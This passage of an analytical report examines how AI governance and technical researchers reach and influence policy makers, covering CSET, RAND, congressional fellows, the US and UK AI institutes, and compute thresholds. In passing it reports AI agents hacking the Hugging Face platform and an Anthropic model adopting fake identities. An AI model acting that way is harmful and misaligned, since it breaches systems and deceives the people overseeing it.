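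Field had no group of governance researchers. If familiarity or a shared social circle matters more than discipline, a political scientist who did a GovAI or ERA fellowship should give answers closer to an alignment researcher's than a machine learning professor would. Governance researchers who came from defence analysis or trade policy, as some at CSET and RAND did, might answer more like the professor. The important division would then split both governance researchers and AI researchers, rather than separate one group from the other.

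A February 2026 survey gives some support to this idea. It covered 59 attendees of a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, who answered before the summit began. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent. This is well above the 2 to 10 per cent that LEAP's median expert gave for an AI-related catastrophe, but the summit's question also covered extinction from causes other than AI and outcomes in which nobody dies.

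When asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, these leaders most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. They may still have thought it important, since the question was about where to add resources and technical research may already have had more of them. One commenter also objected that the organisers had selected people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had given them papers promoting some of those ideas before the summit.

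The organisers divided the answers by how soon people expected AGI, not by whether they worked in governance or technical research. Those who thought AGI likely by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later tended to want fewer. So expectations about timing may explain some disagreements over priorities that look like disagreements between the two fields. If so, governance and technical researchers with the same timelines could often agree on what to do first, even if Wei Dai was right that they start from different assumptions about how well safety measures can work.

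## What access to policy makers does each group have?

Technical researchers need a broker only if they cannot easily reach governments themselves. Both groups do reach governments, through much the same channels:

- Government jobs. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, moved to the White House in 2021. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body for testing AI models, in April 2024.
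- Fellowships that place outsiders in government offices. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile written for donors, the Horizon Fellowship trains experts on AI and biosecurity and places them in the federal government or think tanks. People from either group could apply.
- Testimony. Matheny appeared at a House hearing in June 2023, and CSET's Helen Toner testified to the Senate in April 2026. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the Senate in July 2023.
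- Commissioned research. This is mostly a channel for governance researchers, and especially for RAND. In June 2022, for example, the Department of Homeland Security hired RAND to plan research on countering false information, according to Senator Ted Cruz's letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).
- Private briefings. CSET's analysts gave hundreds in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors in September 2026.

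Researchers' contact with policy makers is easier to show than their influence on policy. Payrolls and hearing records show who worked for whom and who spoke to whom, but showing influence also requires some reason to think that the government would have acted differently without a researcher's advice. The two American cases that have drawn the most attention are the chip export controls and the 2023 executive order on AI.

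### CSET and the chip controls

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models, and only a few companies in a few countries can make these chips or the machines that produce them. In CSET's first years, its analysts studied this supply chain, partly to find steps where the United States and its allies could withhold something that China could not replace. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

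By then Matheny and Ben Buchanan had gone from CSET to work in the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces their moves through records released under freedom of information law. Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He hired Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policies. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports.

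The contact is therefore certain, and Buchanan himself very probably had some influence. How much CSET's research mattered is less clear. The United States began cutting off the Chinese company Huawei from American chip technology in 2019, when CSET had only just opened, so some officials already wanted to use chips as leverage. The White House may have hired from CSET because it agreed with the centre's views. Matheny had also left before the controls came out.

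Officials who want to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China have to know which machines it can't buy elsewhere, and few would have known this without help. CSET's studies probably made the controls easier to design, whether or not they made the government want them. A memo showing that an official took a specific control from a CSET paper would be much better evidence of CSET's influence, especially if nobody else had proposed that control.

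The Examiner focused more on a possible conflict of interest. Between 2019 and 2021 CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and had almost no other funding. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife is the foundation's main donor, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the export controls.

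This is weak evidence of a motive in 2022. Anthropic wrote its letter more than two years after the controls began, and it had no product on sale when they began. The Examiner also accepts that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The released records support him on one point. Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

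### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied his House testimony. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required developers of models above a compute threshold to report on their training and safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order.

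Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited three main pieces of evidence against RAND in his letter to Matheny the following September. Matheny had said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4. And the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

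A RAND spokesperson said it provided initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also quotes RAND's Jeffrey Hiday, who replied more generally that RAND exists to research important topics and share its work. RAND and its critics therefore agree that it gave the White House material for the order. They disagree about how much it gave and how much of that ended up in the final text.

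This is better evidence of influence than anything in the chip case, since drafts can directly affect an order's wording. Alstott's six recommendations are weaker evidence than they seem, because he testified only six weeks before Biden signed, when the White House must already have been well into its drafting. The White House may have followed his advice, he may have recommended what he knew it was planning, or both may have drawn on ideas that were widely discussed that year.

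RAND was also one adviser among many. Good Morning America reported that Barack Obama spoke to AI company leaders, campaigners and academics to inform the administration's approach, and a White House official said that Biden was involved throughout. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who later worked at the AI Safety Institute, considers Buchanan one of the order's chief architects. RAND therefore probably influenced parts of Section 4, but the order would probably have been issued without RAND.

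Cruz was also hostile to the order. He saw it as a plan to control speech, and much of his letter is about misinformation research rather than AI safety. But the House Science Committee worried about RAND too. In December 2023 it wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was to work out how to test models under the order. It was concerned that research from groups such as RAND might influence this work, as DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) recounts.

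### Fellows in congressional offices

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised another Politico report, published in October 2023, about fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid. More than a dozen fellows worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing scheme for AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

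Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. They feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. A year later, Cruz made almost the opposite complaint, that people with the same funding were burdening AI with regulation. But he and the earlier critics both thought the big AI companies would benefit.

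The Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy funds and which has Matheny on its board, describes its fellowship as a way to fill a gap in knowledge. *The Chronicle of Philanthropy's Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.? (2023)*, an interview with Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot from the month after the report, presents its aim as supplying public servants who understand technology. On this account, fellows give an office expertise it lacks and don't advocate a policy. But even without recommending a bill, a fellow can still affect which risks a senator hears about first.

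The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, the law behind many such placements, lets outside employers lend people to the government but does not specify who pays their salaries. The government reimbursed Buchanan's salary, Stanford University paid Reich's, and a foundation paid for the fellows in Politico's report. The worry about hidden influence is most reasonable in the last case, because the foundation had views about what AI policy should be.

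What the fellows achieved is uncertain. In May 2024 Schumer and the same three senators published a roadmap for AI policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observed that it drew headlines for its focus on innovation, although it also had a section on guarding against risks. This is roughly consistent with the fellows having some influence but a good deal of competition. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, far more than the salaries of a dozen fellows would cost. However, fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

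Frazier thought the wider AI safety community had not yet shown that it could change policy. An open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had drawn attention but had not slowed the companies down. Over two years later, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Congress was still not passing AI bills, despite a run of alarming incidents. Fellows had reached the right offices, but that access gave them little influence over the law while Congress was not passing AI bills.

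### Who lost and gained access after January 2025

Access to the White House depends heavily on who is president. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the officials who had written it left. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's leading AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. They could still publish and testify, but they no longer took part in the administration's internal discussions.

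Their successors came largely from the technology industry. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, were key architects of the new administration's AI agenda, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Michael Kratsios became director of the White House science office. Between Trump's two terms, he had worked for a time as a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, according to Tech Policy Press. The administration published its main AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025.

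Think tanks as a group kept their access. Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan, had come from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and discussed his experience on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security publication. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, held an event with Kratsios about the plan and published the discussion as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. The plan was already finished, so the event shows that CSIS and Kratsios were on good terms, but not that he took its advice.

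Personal contact seems to matter as much as ever. Someone who worked on AI in Trump's White House told Statecraft, an interview series, that many people have few settled ways of thinking about the subject. The interviewee also found it enormously useful to visit the relevant agencies in person. Haas would expect experts to influence officials this uncertain, but the officials first have to give them access.

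In December 2025 Trump signed an order to override state AI laws, a cause he and Sacks had pursued on the industry's behalf. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that populists in his own movement tried and failed to change the order at the last minute. If political allies could not change the text, researchers with ties to the previous administration had little chance of doing so.

In 2026 the Trump administration became more interested in safety, at least where it affected national security. By May it had resumed testing advanced models, partly because of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Fortune (2026) that this was "a 180" for an administration that had opposed regulation. Later in May a planned order on AI and cybersecurity stalled, and Axios' *AI+ Government* judged that those who wanted faster development had won for the time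 being. That lasted only until early June, when Trump issued an order.

The June order complicates any claim about access. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called it a rehash of proposals from Biden's order, bipartisan bills and earlier intelligence legislation (Senator Warner's office, 2026). He had a partisan reason to say so, but if he was right, some of the ideas in Biden's order came back without the people who had written it. RAND's advice may have stayed influential after RAND lost its access, or any government that faces models this powerful may arrive at similar measures whoever advises it. If the second explanation is right, RAND probably had less influence in 2023 than its critics believed.

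By mid-June Sacks was stepping back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had gained influence and just imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. According to Axios, this amounted to a licensing regime that could eventually affect other developers. Lutnick had used export law to impose a form of the AI licensing that Blumenthal proposed in 2023.

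The companies' own access was also insecure. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Technical researchers at a company may therefore lose access to policy makers because of a dispute unrelated to their research.

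Congress stayed more open than the White House. Toner testified to Congress in April 2026, when CSET's former leaders had been out of the White House for over a year. Committee and subcommittee chairs invite hearing witnesses but usually let the minority party choose some, and a minority party that opposes the president often wants someone who will criticise the administration. This makes access to Congress easier to keep, but such a witness may be speaking to people who have already made up their minds.

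### Technical researchers inside government

Technical researchers can also reach policy makers without think tanks or hearings by working for a government. At the US AI Safety Institute, Christiano was responsible for designing tests of unreleased models, mainly for risks to national security. AI companies voluntarily gave the institute access to the models. The institute could not make rules, but it could tell the officials who made them what a model could do.

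Some critics objected to him as strongly as others had objected to RAND, and his technical training evidently did not protect him from the charge of being an ideologue. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described him as predicting a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The same article quotes a social media post that puts his estimate at a 50 per cent chance of doom once AI systems reach human-level intelligence, which is a narrower claim.

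Reich joined the institute on the same day as Christiano. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), a talk to a technical audience at the safety research group FAR.AI, he said he had no technical training. He had come to the subject by teaching a course on ethics and technology with a Stanford computer scientist. He was roughly the institute's fifth employee, and joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing.

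Reich helped to launch an international network of AI testing institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members. The organisers had to decide whom to admit. A network based on democracy and human rights would leave China out, while one based on the open science of AI safety would admit any government that wanted to join. Testing models could not settle that choice, but someone who knew nothing about the tests would struggle to judge what the members could safely share. Reich's job therefore does not fit a division in which technical researchers staff the institutes and governance researchers write reports about them.

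He gave watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, as another example of how the two kinds of work depend on each other. A legislature can require watermarks but lacks the expertise to write the technical standard, and without a standard nobody can enforce the law. Christiano and Reich did different parts of one institution's work, which looks more like a division of labour than brokerage. Reich later acted somewhat as a broker when he explained to FAR.AI's technical researchers how the government had used people like them.

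Reich left on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, partly because he was on sabbatical and had other projects to finish. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, also left. In March, Reich believed that most of their colleagues had stayed and would be just as useful to the new administration because they focused on national security. He was largely right. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, but CAISI would continue to evaluate models.

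Its staff were still exposed to politics. In April 2026 the administration planned to put a former Anthropic researcher named Burns in charge of CAISI and then changed its mind (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing unit. That month the Republican senator Ted Budd defended the unit's experts as a trusted resource for leading AI developers and praised its work on security weaknesses in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

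Britain's institute is older than the American one and has been more stable. The British government had already announced it when Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced the American institute in November 2023, and the British institute continued through a change of governing party in July 2024. In early 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, which, as far as Reich could tell, was only a change of branding.

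The British institute also draws on both groups. Its technical staff test models, and Irwin counted its report of an Anthropic model that took on several fake identities among the warnings that Congress was neglecting in September 2026. Some GovAI fellows have gone on to work at the institute, and Edward Foley moved from the institute to GovAI. A minister can get both test results and policy options for a new model from the institute, without an outside broker to connect them.

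### Hinton's closed briefing

The best recent example of direct access by a scientist is the briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for 16 September 2026. Curi (2026) reported the plan in *Scoop* a week beforehand. Sanders, who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, invited senators of both parties to hear three speakers for an hour: Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

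Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. But in his invitation, Sanders drew his colleagues' attention to a widely read post by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and written in the post that neither company took the dangers seriously. Hinton had likewise left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. Company researchers can have excellent information and still find it easier to share with senators after resigning.

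This was a briefing, not a hearing, so nobody testified under oath and there is no official record, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Public accounts come from people who spoke to reporters afterwards. Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He also said that people used to expect superintelligence in 30 or 50 years but many researchers now expect it within a few, and added, "We need to slow down," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

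Little of this came from Hinton's own technical work. He reported what other researchers expected, as a broker might, and recommended a policy, as Pielke's issue advocate does. His scientific reputation gave him access to policy makers, but someone from GovAI or RAND could have made the same points. Cotra's evidence was different because she had studied the hacking incident directly and could presumably answer questions about what the agents had done.

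Direct access did not bring a broader audience. Members of both chambers attended, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News (*'AI 대부' 힌턴*, 2026). Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance that a superior AI species would endanger humanity should be taken seriously, and that Congress was not yet ready to attempt a global solution.

Senior members of both parties had by then reopened talks on AI legislation because the Hugging Face attack had revived their interest. The attack had also prompted a House bill, from one Democrat and one Republican, that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his own bill, which aimed to keep AI agents under human control, by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the request by objecting.

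## Do governance researchers carry technical findings into policy, or produce their own?

Access to policy makers makes someone a broker only if they use it to pass on another group's knowledge. Compute thresholds are a good test of whether governance researchers do this. The thresholds grew out of research on how language models improve, and within six years officials and legislators had put them into US federal, European and Californian rules.

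### From a curve to a legal line

A language model's training compute is the total number of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train it. Each calculation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the curve in 2022. Other researchers, including Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, measured how much compute developers were using. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that this amount had grown about fourfold every year since around 2010.

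These findings relate prediction error to the size of training runs. The curve doesn't show a point at which models become dangerous, so anyone setting a legal threshold has to base it on something else.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), governance researchers Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues called for safety standards, reporting duties and enforcement for models that might have dangerous capabilities. A regulator would have to identify these models before anyone trained them, and they acknowledge in an appendix that no rigorous method exists for doing so. The simplest option they list is to cover every general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP.

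Anderljung and colleagues liked this option because it is simple and objective, and because a developer who can spend about $100 million on compute can probably afford to comply. They saw its main weakness as improving algorithms, which let the same compute produce a more capable model, so dangerous models will increasingly fall below the threshold. They suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. They made no definite recommendation.

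The paper's 24 authors came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities, think tanks and a law firm. The six lead authors include a political scientist, an economist and a lawyer, but nobody known mainly for machine learning research. The other 18 include two computer scientists from industry, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab.

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The requirement was in Section 4, for which RAND reportedly supplied drafts. *Frontier AI Regulation*, first published in July 2023, includes the same 10²⁶ figure in a later version. If the first version also included it, the figure appeared there more than three months before the order.

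That would still not prove that the White House took its number from there. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complained that none of the policies justified its choice of number, and that it was very hard to trace how thresholds had spread so quickly. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure. Hooker thought the American figures had probably influenced the European debate.

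GovAI's papers and *Frontier AI Regulation* rely openly on research on scaling, as they would if governance researchers carry technical findings into policy. But executive orders have no footnotes, so whether the findings reached policy through these papers can't be traced by citation and can only be guessed.

### How to estimate training compute

A common rule of thumb is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

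The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is almost four times the EU's threshold but only 38 per cent of the American one. A model of the same size would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

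Developers can do this calculation before they start training, which is one reason regulators like it. Outsiders can also check it roughly. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, training Llama would have taken 20,000 of these chips ten weeks, and a company that rents out chips would notice a customer using that many.

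The formula covers only the main training run, called pre-training. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions. Heim and Koessler would leave out this later training, because research on scaling covers only pre-training and because the many other companies that adapt the same model would each have to recalculate. They also say that later training usually adds only about 1 per cent, and 14 per cent in the largest case they know of for this kind of model. The EU's Act suggests including it. Including it makes no difference for Llama, since even another 14 per cent would give 4.3 × 10²⁵, still between the two thresholds. It would matter for a model just under a threshold, or one that got much of its ability from later training.

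### Hooker's criticism

Hooker mainly objects that training compute does not track risk well enough to support a fixed threshold. She points out that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters averaged 77 per cent in 2024, about twice the 2022 figure.

However, comparing parameters exaggerates the point, because the laws set their thresholds in compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The 6ND rule gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute despite having less than a twentieth of its parameters. Both models are also below the EU's line, so the example does not show that a model below the line can match one above it.

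Her other objections do not depend on that comparison:

- Developers can make a finished model much better by letting it reason at length, choose the best of several answers or look things up. Estimates of the gain from some of these techniques range from 5 to 20 times the training compute, and none of it counts towards the threshold.
- Scaling research predicts loss fairly well, but it does not reliably predict when a model will gain a particular ability. So nobody can give a scientific reason for choosing 10²⁶ over a number somewhat higher or lower.
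- The rules leave too much undefined. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of themselves for each token, and the laws do not specify whether to count the whole model. A developer could also avoid the lower American line for biology by keeping biological data just under half of the total.
- Two models with the same compute count as equally risky, even if only one of them has had safety training.

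Hooker recommends replacing the fixed threshold with one that changes each year. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with tests of performance and risk, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. They would therefore always examine some models, including ones already in use. But they would do so even in a year when none was dangerous, and a developer could not be sure of its model's rank until it knew what its rivals had built.

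Hooker's employer, Cohere, turned her case into a briefing for officials, so she did not need a governance researcher to present it to them. *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends alternative tests, moving thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere sells language models, so it had a stake in the outcome, though most of the advice is close to what Hooker had argued in her essay.

### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

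Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI, accept much of this. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, citing Hooker. On this point they follow technical opinion, as brokers would.

They disagree with Hooker about how a crude measure should be used. In their scheme, a threshold is used only to select models for closer scrutiny. A developer whose model crosses it has to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results determine what safeguards the model needs. They compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, which require extra checks of any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if it is harmless. They say Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about this role and misdescribes the existing rules. *Risk thresholds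 for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as a first filter and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. The developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork and testing, and under the EU's Act can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the second stage cannot correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler suggested leaving a margin for future improvements, perhaps by setting the threshold ten times lower. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought later enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

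Less than a year later, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as models above it if run with far more computation, and that this threatened to "break this entire approach". The paper also notes that a model as old as GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times the computation. Counting this computation toward the threshold would be awkward, because whether a model was covered would then depend on how people used it.

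By 2026 the list of weaknesses had grown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats such techniques as legal loopholes and looks for ways to close them. Heim and Koessler may still be right that small models will not overtake much larger ones, but Hooker's warning that the measure would soon become outdated has held up well.

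Fixed thresholds also have the opposite problem. In early 2025 no known model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 81 models will have crossed it and 165 will have crossed 10²⁵. Many of these will be far from the state of the art. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* had pointed out that people usually take "frontier" to mean the most advanced models, but a definition based on danger will in time include old ones. A regulator who wants to watch unfamiliar models should raise the threshold as the frontier moves, whereas one who worries about a particular ability, such as help with making a weapon, should lower it as algorithms improve.

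Governance and technical researchers did not line up on opposite sides. Hooker co-authored *Frontier AI Regulation*, and she thanks Heim, Markus Anderljung, Helen Toner and Yoshua Bengio for comments on her essay, though she sought out people with different views and they did not necessarily agree with her. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at Hugging Face, said that thresholds had arisen in "good faith" but were starting to become obsolete. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that some of the opposition was an attempt to avoid any regulation.

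### What changed on the way into law

Technical researchers supplied a correlation and a record of how fast training runs were growing. Governance researchers turned these into a rule by asking what a regulator needs, such as a measure that is inexpensive, known in advance and hard to evade, and they tied the rule to particular duties. Most of the uncertainty disappeared in the process. *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions 10²⁶ as an example in a passage that explicitly makes no recommendation, but the order uses the same number to determine who has to report.

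Biden's order and the EU's Act did not adopt the proposal for lowering the thresholds by a formula either. They let officials revise the thresholds instead, which is more flexible but works only if officials do so.

| Rule | How it picks out models | What developers have to do | Room for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Report on training, security and safety tests | The commerce secretary could change the definition |
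| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Developers can contest the label, and the Commission can amend the line |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, including later training; extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | A state agency recommends updates each year |
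| Trump's order of June 2026 | Classified benchmark tests | Encourages developers to give the government early access | The order rules out licensing |

California's legislators wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Between the two bills, a group of experts advised the state on regulating frontier models. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, told the group that some threshold was necessary but that any threshold would become obsolete, so it recommended combining compute with other measures and making the definition easy to update. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, and its yearly review goes some way towards keeping the definition easy to update. This fits LawAI's advice, but others were recommending similar things.

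The American government has since moved further away from using compute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 order relies on a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems count as covered frontier models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages companies to give the government access 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline. Tests of what a model can do are closer to what Hooker wanted. Heim and Koessler wanted them too, but as a second stage rather than the first, because nobody can run them until the model exists.

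### Has governance research changed the technical agenda?

The clearest recent sign that governance research also influences technical research is in the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 edition, after a meeting Singapore organised that May. The 2025 edition had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that nobody manages to prevent. This part includes a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

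Governance researchers had already written about both subjects. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that risk depends partly on how well institutions can deal with attacks and emergencies, and cited a paper on this by former GovAI fellow Jamie Bernardi and colleagues. Alan Chan of GovAI had led the 2025 paper on the shared systems that agents will need, and he contributed to the 2026 Consensus.

So governance researchers probably had some influence, but it may have been modest. The Consensus attributes the new part to the growing number of incidents, which had shown that prevention was not enough. Technical researchers could have reached that conclusion on their own, since anyone who works in computer security plans for break-ins. Governance researchers probably influenced the content of the new part more than the decision to add it.

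### Who writes the joint documents?

The Singapore Consensus also shows governance and technical researchers addressing governments together. The table below groups its 14 steering committee members and three lead writers by the field they have mainly worked in, or by what their organisation does if they are not primarily researchers.

| Field | Steering committee | Lead writers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science or machine learning | Yoshua Bengio, Mohan Kankanhalli, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen | Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann |
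| Governance or public policy | Lee Wan Sie, Chris Meserole, Brian Tse, Xue Lan | Oskar Galeev |
| Both | Max Tegmark | |

Technical researchers outnumber governance people by about two to one. Some of the labels are debatable. Casper, for example, has also written about policy. Sorting all the contributors this way would be less reliable because the Consensus gives only an employer for most of them, and you couldn't tell from Chan's employer that he has a doctorate in computer science.

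At least 11 contributors work for governments or public bodies, including the British, Korean and Japanese AI institutes and the EU's AI Office. Others work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. So officials and technical researchers worked on the same text, without needing a think tank as an intermediary.

Someone still had to translate the research for policymakers, and the group that produced it did so itself. The Consensus describes itself as scientific and not as a policy document, yet it contains a note that rearranges its research priorities by policy area, such as child safety or misuse in cyberattacks. An official responsible for child safety can learn from that part that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt existing tools.

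The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, without recommending particular policies. In Pielke's terms, its authors act mostly as science arbiters. Bengio led the first edition, which 96 experts helped write and 30 countries endorsed. It appeared in 2025, and the second edition followed in February 2026.

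By the same classification, technical researchers held the first edition's two leading roles, with Bengio as chair and Mindermann as scientific lead. Bengio also chaired the second, but its lead writers were Stephen Clare, who came from policy research, and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI. These few people can't represent a hundred authors, but their roles show that Bengio, a computer scientist, was willing to put his name to a scientific report whose text governance researchers had coordinated.

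### Should NeurIPS form a scientific consensus?

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), a researcher at Stanford, proposes giving machine learning researchers a larger role in policy through NeurIPS, their field's leading conference. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but thinks nobody has an established process for forming a consensus.

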